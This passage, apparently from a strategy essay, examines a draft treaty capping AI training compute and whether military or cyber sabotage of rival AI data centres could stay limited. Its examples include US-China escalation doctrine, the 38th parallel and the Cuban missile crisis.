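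The conditions for stopping are weaker. The coalition can certify that the activity has ceased, but the attacker can also end the action by deciding on its own that the threat has passed, which suggests it could also decide that the threat remains. Bombing computers does not destroy the knowledge of how to build AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit three years from now could match one 27 times as large today, unless the ban on research had worked. An attacker who took this seriously might find it hard to say when the danger was over.

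Members would also promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as provocative, and not to retaliate. The government whose data centre was attacked would be the least likely to keep that promise, especially if it denied having broken the treaty, and a state that never signed would not be bound by it. But the clause could still keep a war small, because the attacked state's allies would have agreed beforehand that such an attack was no reason to join in.

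The governing council would review each attack and could act against a member that had misused the article. The United States and China would be its first members, so if one attacked the other, both would be among the judges. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They also say the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

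### Whether an agreed text can create a line

Two rivals would never settle on a limit of 10²⁴ operations without talking, so it is not a focal point in Schelling's sense. A model does not change in any distinct way at that number, and 2 × 10²⁴ would serve as well. But once both rivals had signed an agreement setting the limit, it would be the only number each could expect the other to have in mind.

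Governments can come to recognise such a line, as they did with the 38th parallel in Korea. Two American officers chose it from a map in 1945 to divide the areas in which Soviet and American forces would accept the Japanese surrender. It followed no river or mountain range. When North Korean troops crossed it five years later, other governments saw an invasion. By then, though, there had been soldiers and rival governments on the two sides for years.

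A clearly written rule can still fail, as the submarine rule of the 1930s did when Germany found that it gained more by breaking it. The draft treaty would face similar pressure. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the proposed limit. Members would have to stop training runs as large as some they already carry out, and each would be tempted to continue if it suspected that the other had not stopped.

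A treaty can therefore define a line where the situation offers none, but it can't make governments want to keep to it. It is better suited to setting the red line than to limiting force. In peacetime, inspectors can count chips and operations and compare them with an exact limit. Once missiles are flying, a government has to judge from the damage what is "necessary" and "proportionate", and it is as uncertain as a government with no treaty.

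### The United States and China

Limits on sabotage would have to work between the United States and China. In China, the state and technology companies have close ties. A 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to support intelligence work, and The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* claims that China can put its technology sector to work for its armed forces "tomorrow", whereas the United States would first have to pass a bill. This overstates the difference, since the Pentagon already buys AI from American companies under contract. Still, the difference could affect how each side classifies the other's data centres. An American planner might see a private Chinese company's servers as belonging to the state, while Americans would see an attack on OpenAI's servers as an attack on a business.

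Private ownership also makes it harder to predict how Washington would respond. Gekker and colleagues note that the government has made no clear commitment to protect company-owned AI. A Chinese attacker could hope that Washington would treat sabotage as a commercial dispute, but the attacker could be badly wrong.

Chinese military writers discuss controlling escalation as part of "war control". *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's Academy of Military Science, treats this as deliberately regulating how a war begins, how far it grows and how it ends. Some of this writing recommends seizing the initiative early. Kaufman and Hartnett (2016) warned in *Managing Conflict* that steps Chinese authors describe as ways to control a crisis could look like escalation to an opponent. For example, the planners of a sudden, heavy cyberattack on American data centres might see it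 as a way to end a crisis quickly, even if it looked like escalation to the United States.

Chinese strategists also seem to see the line between conventional and nuclear war much as Schelling did. Cunningham and Fravel (2019), in *Dangerous Confidence?*, found that they doubted a nuclear war could stay limited but were fairly confident that a conventional war with the United States would not become nuclear. That confidence could make a missile strike on a data centre look safer to Beijing than to Washington. All these works predate the proposals to sabotage AI projects, so applying them to AI requires inference.

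Discussion of such attacks has moved closer to policy. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, published a report on AI and the superpowers by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. According to *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), Stokes wants the United States to prepare for the possibility that China reaches human-level AI first, with options that include bombing Chinese data centres. He thinks cyber sabotage "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". This reverses the usual scenario, in which China is behind and does the sabotaging. The proposal comes from a think tank and is not a government position.

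*Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (Atlantic Council, 2026) reports that in September, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between the two governments' leaders. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with hotlines between officials and a joint promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. "No first use" is as simple as "no gas", but the victim would have to work out whether an AI had driven the attack.

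### Whether a strike on a decisive project could look limited

Limited war depends on each side having something left to lose. If superintelligence would determine which states survive as independent powers, an attacker who destroys a rival's AI project destroys the rival's most important asset. Sparing the rival's cities, factories and army would be real restraint, but the rival might expect to lose control of them all once the attacker finished its own AI.

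According to CNAS (2026), Stokes's report holds that building human-level AI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power. If so, a victim could regard the loss of a data centre as a serious but bearable blow to an industry, but the attacker would also have much less reason to strike. The belief that human-level AI would bring dominance makes such an attack worth the risk, and it also makes it hard for the victim to see the attack as limited.

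The two sides might also disagree about the stakes. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. If the United States bombed data centres that Chinese leaders considered ordinary industry, they would see an unprovoked attack on their territory and look for a larger purpose behind it.

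Rendall and colleagues add that a state might nonetheless risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis ended without war partly because the Soviet Union could remove its missiles from Cuba and still have others at home. A similar compromise may not be possible over an AI project, because a government that gives up its most advanced work may have nothing comparable left.

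An attacker could give better evidence of limited aims by stopping its own project as well. A state that wanted dominance would almost never do this, because it would be giving up its chance at dominance just as its rival fell behind. Delaney thinks that China, if it were worried enough to attack, would probably also accept constraints on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. The draft treaty would bind both countries to the same halt, which is one reason an attack under it might look less like a bid for power. But the victim would have to be able to check the attacker's halt, because the attacker could otherwise pause for a month and start again once its rival's servers were gone. The victim would therefore want inspectors in the attacker's data centres before it believed that the halt was real and the attacker's aims were limited.
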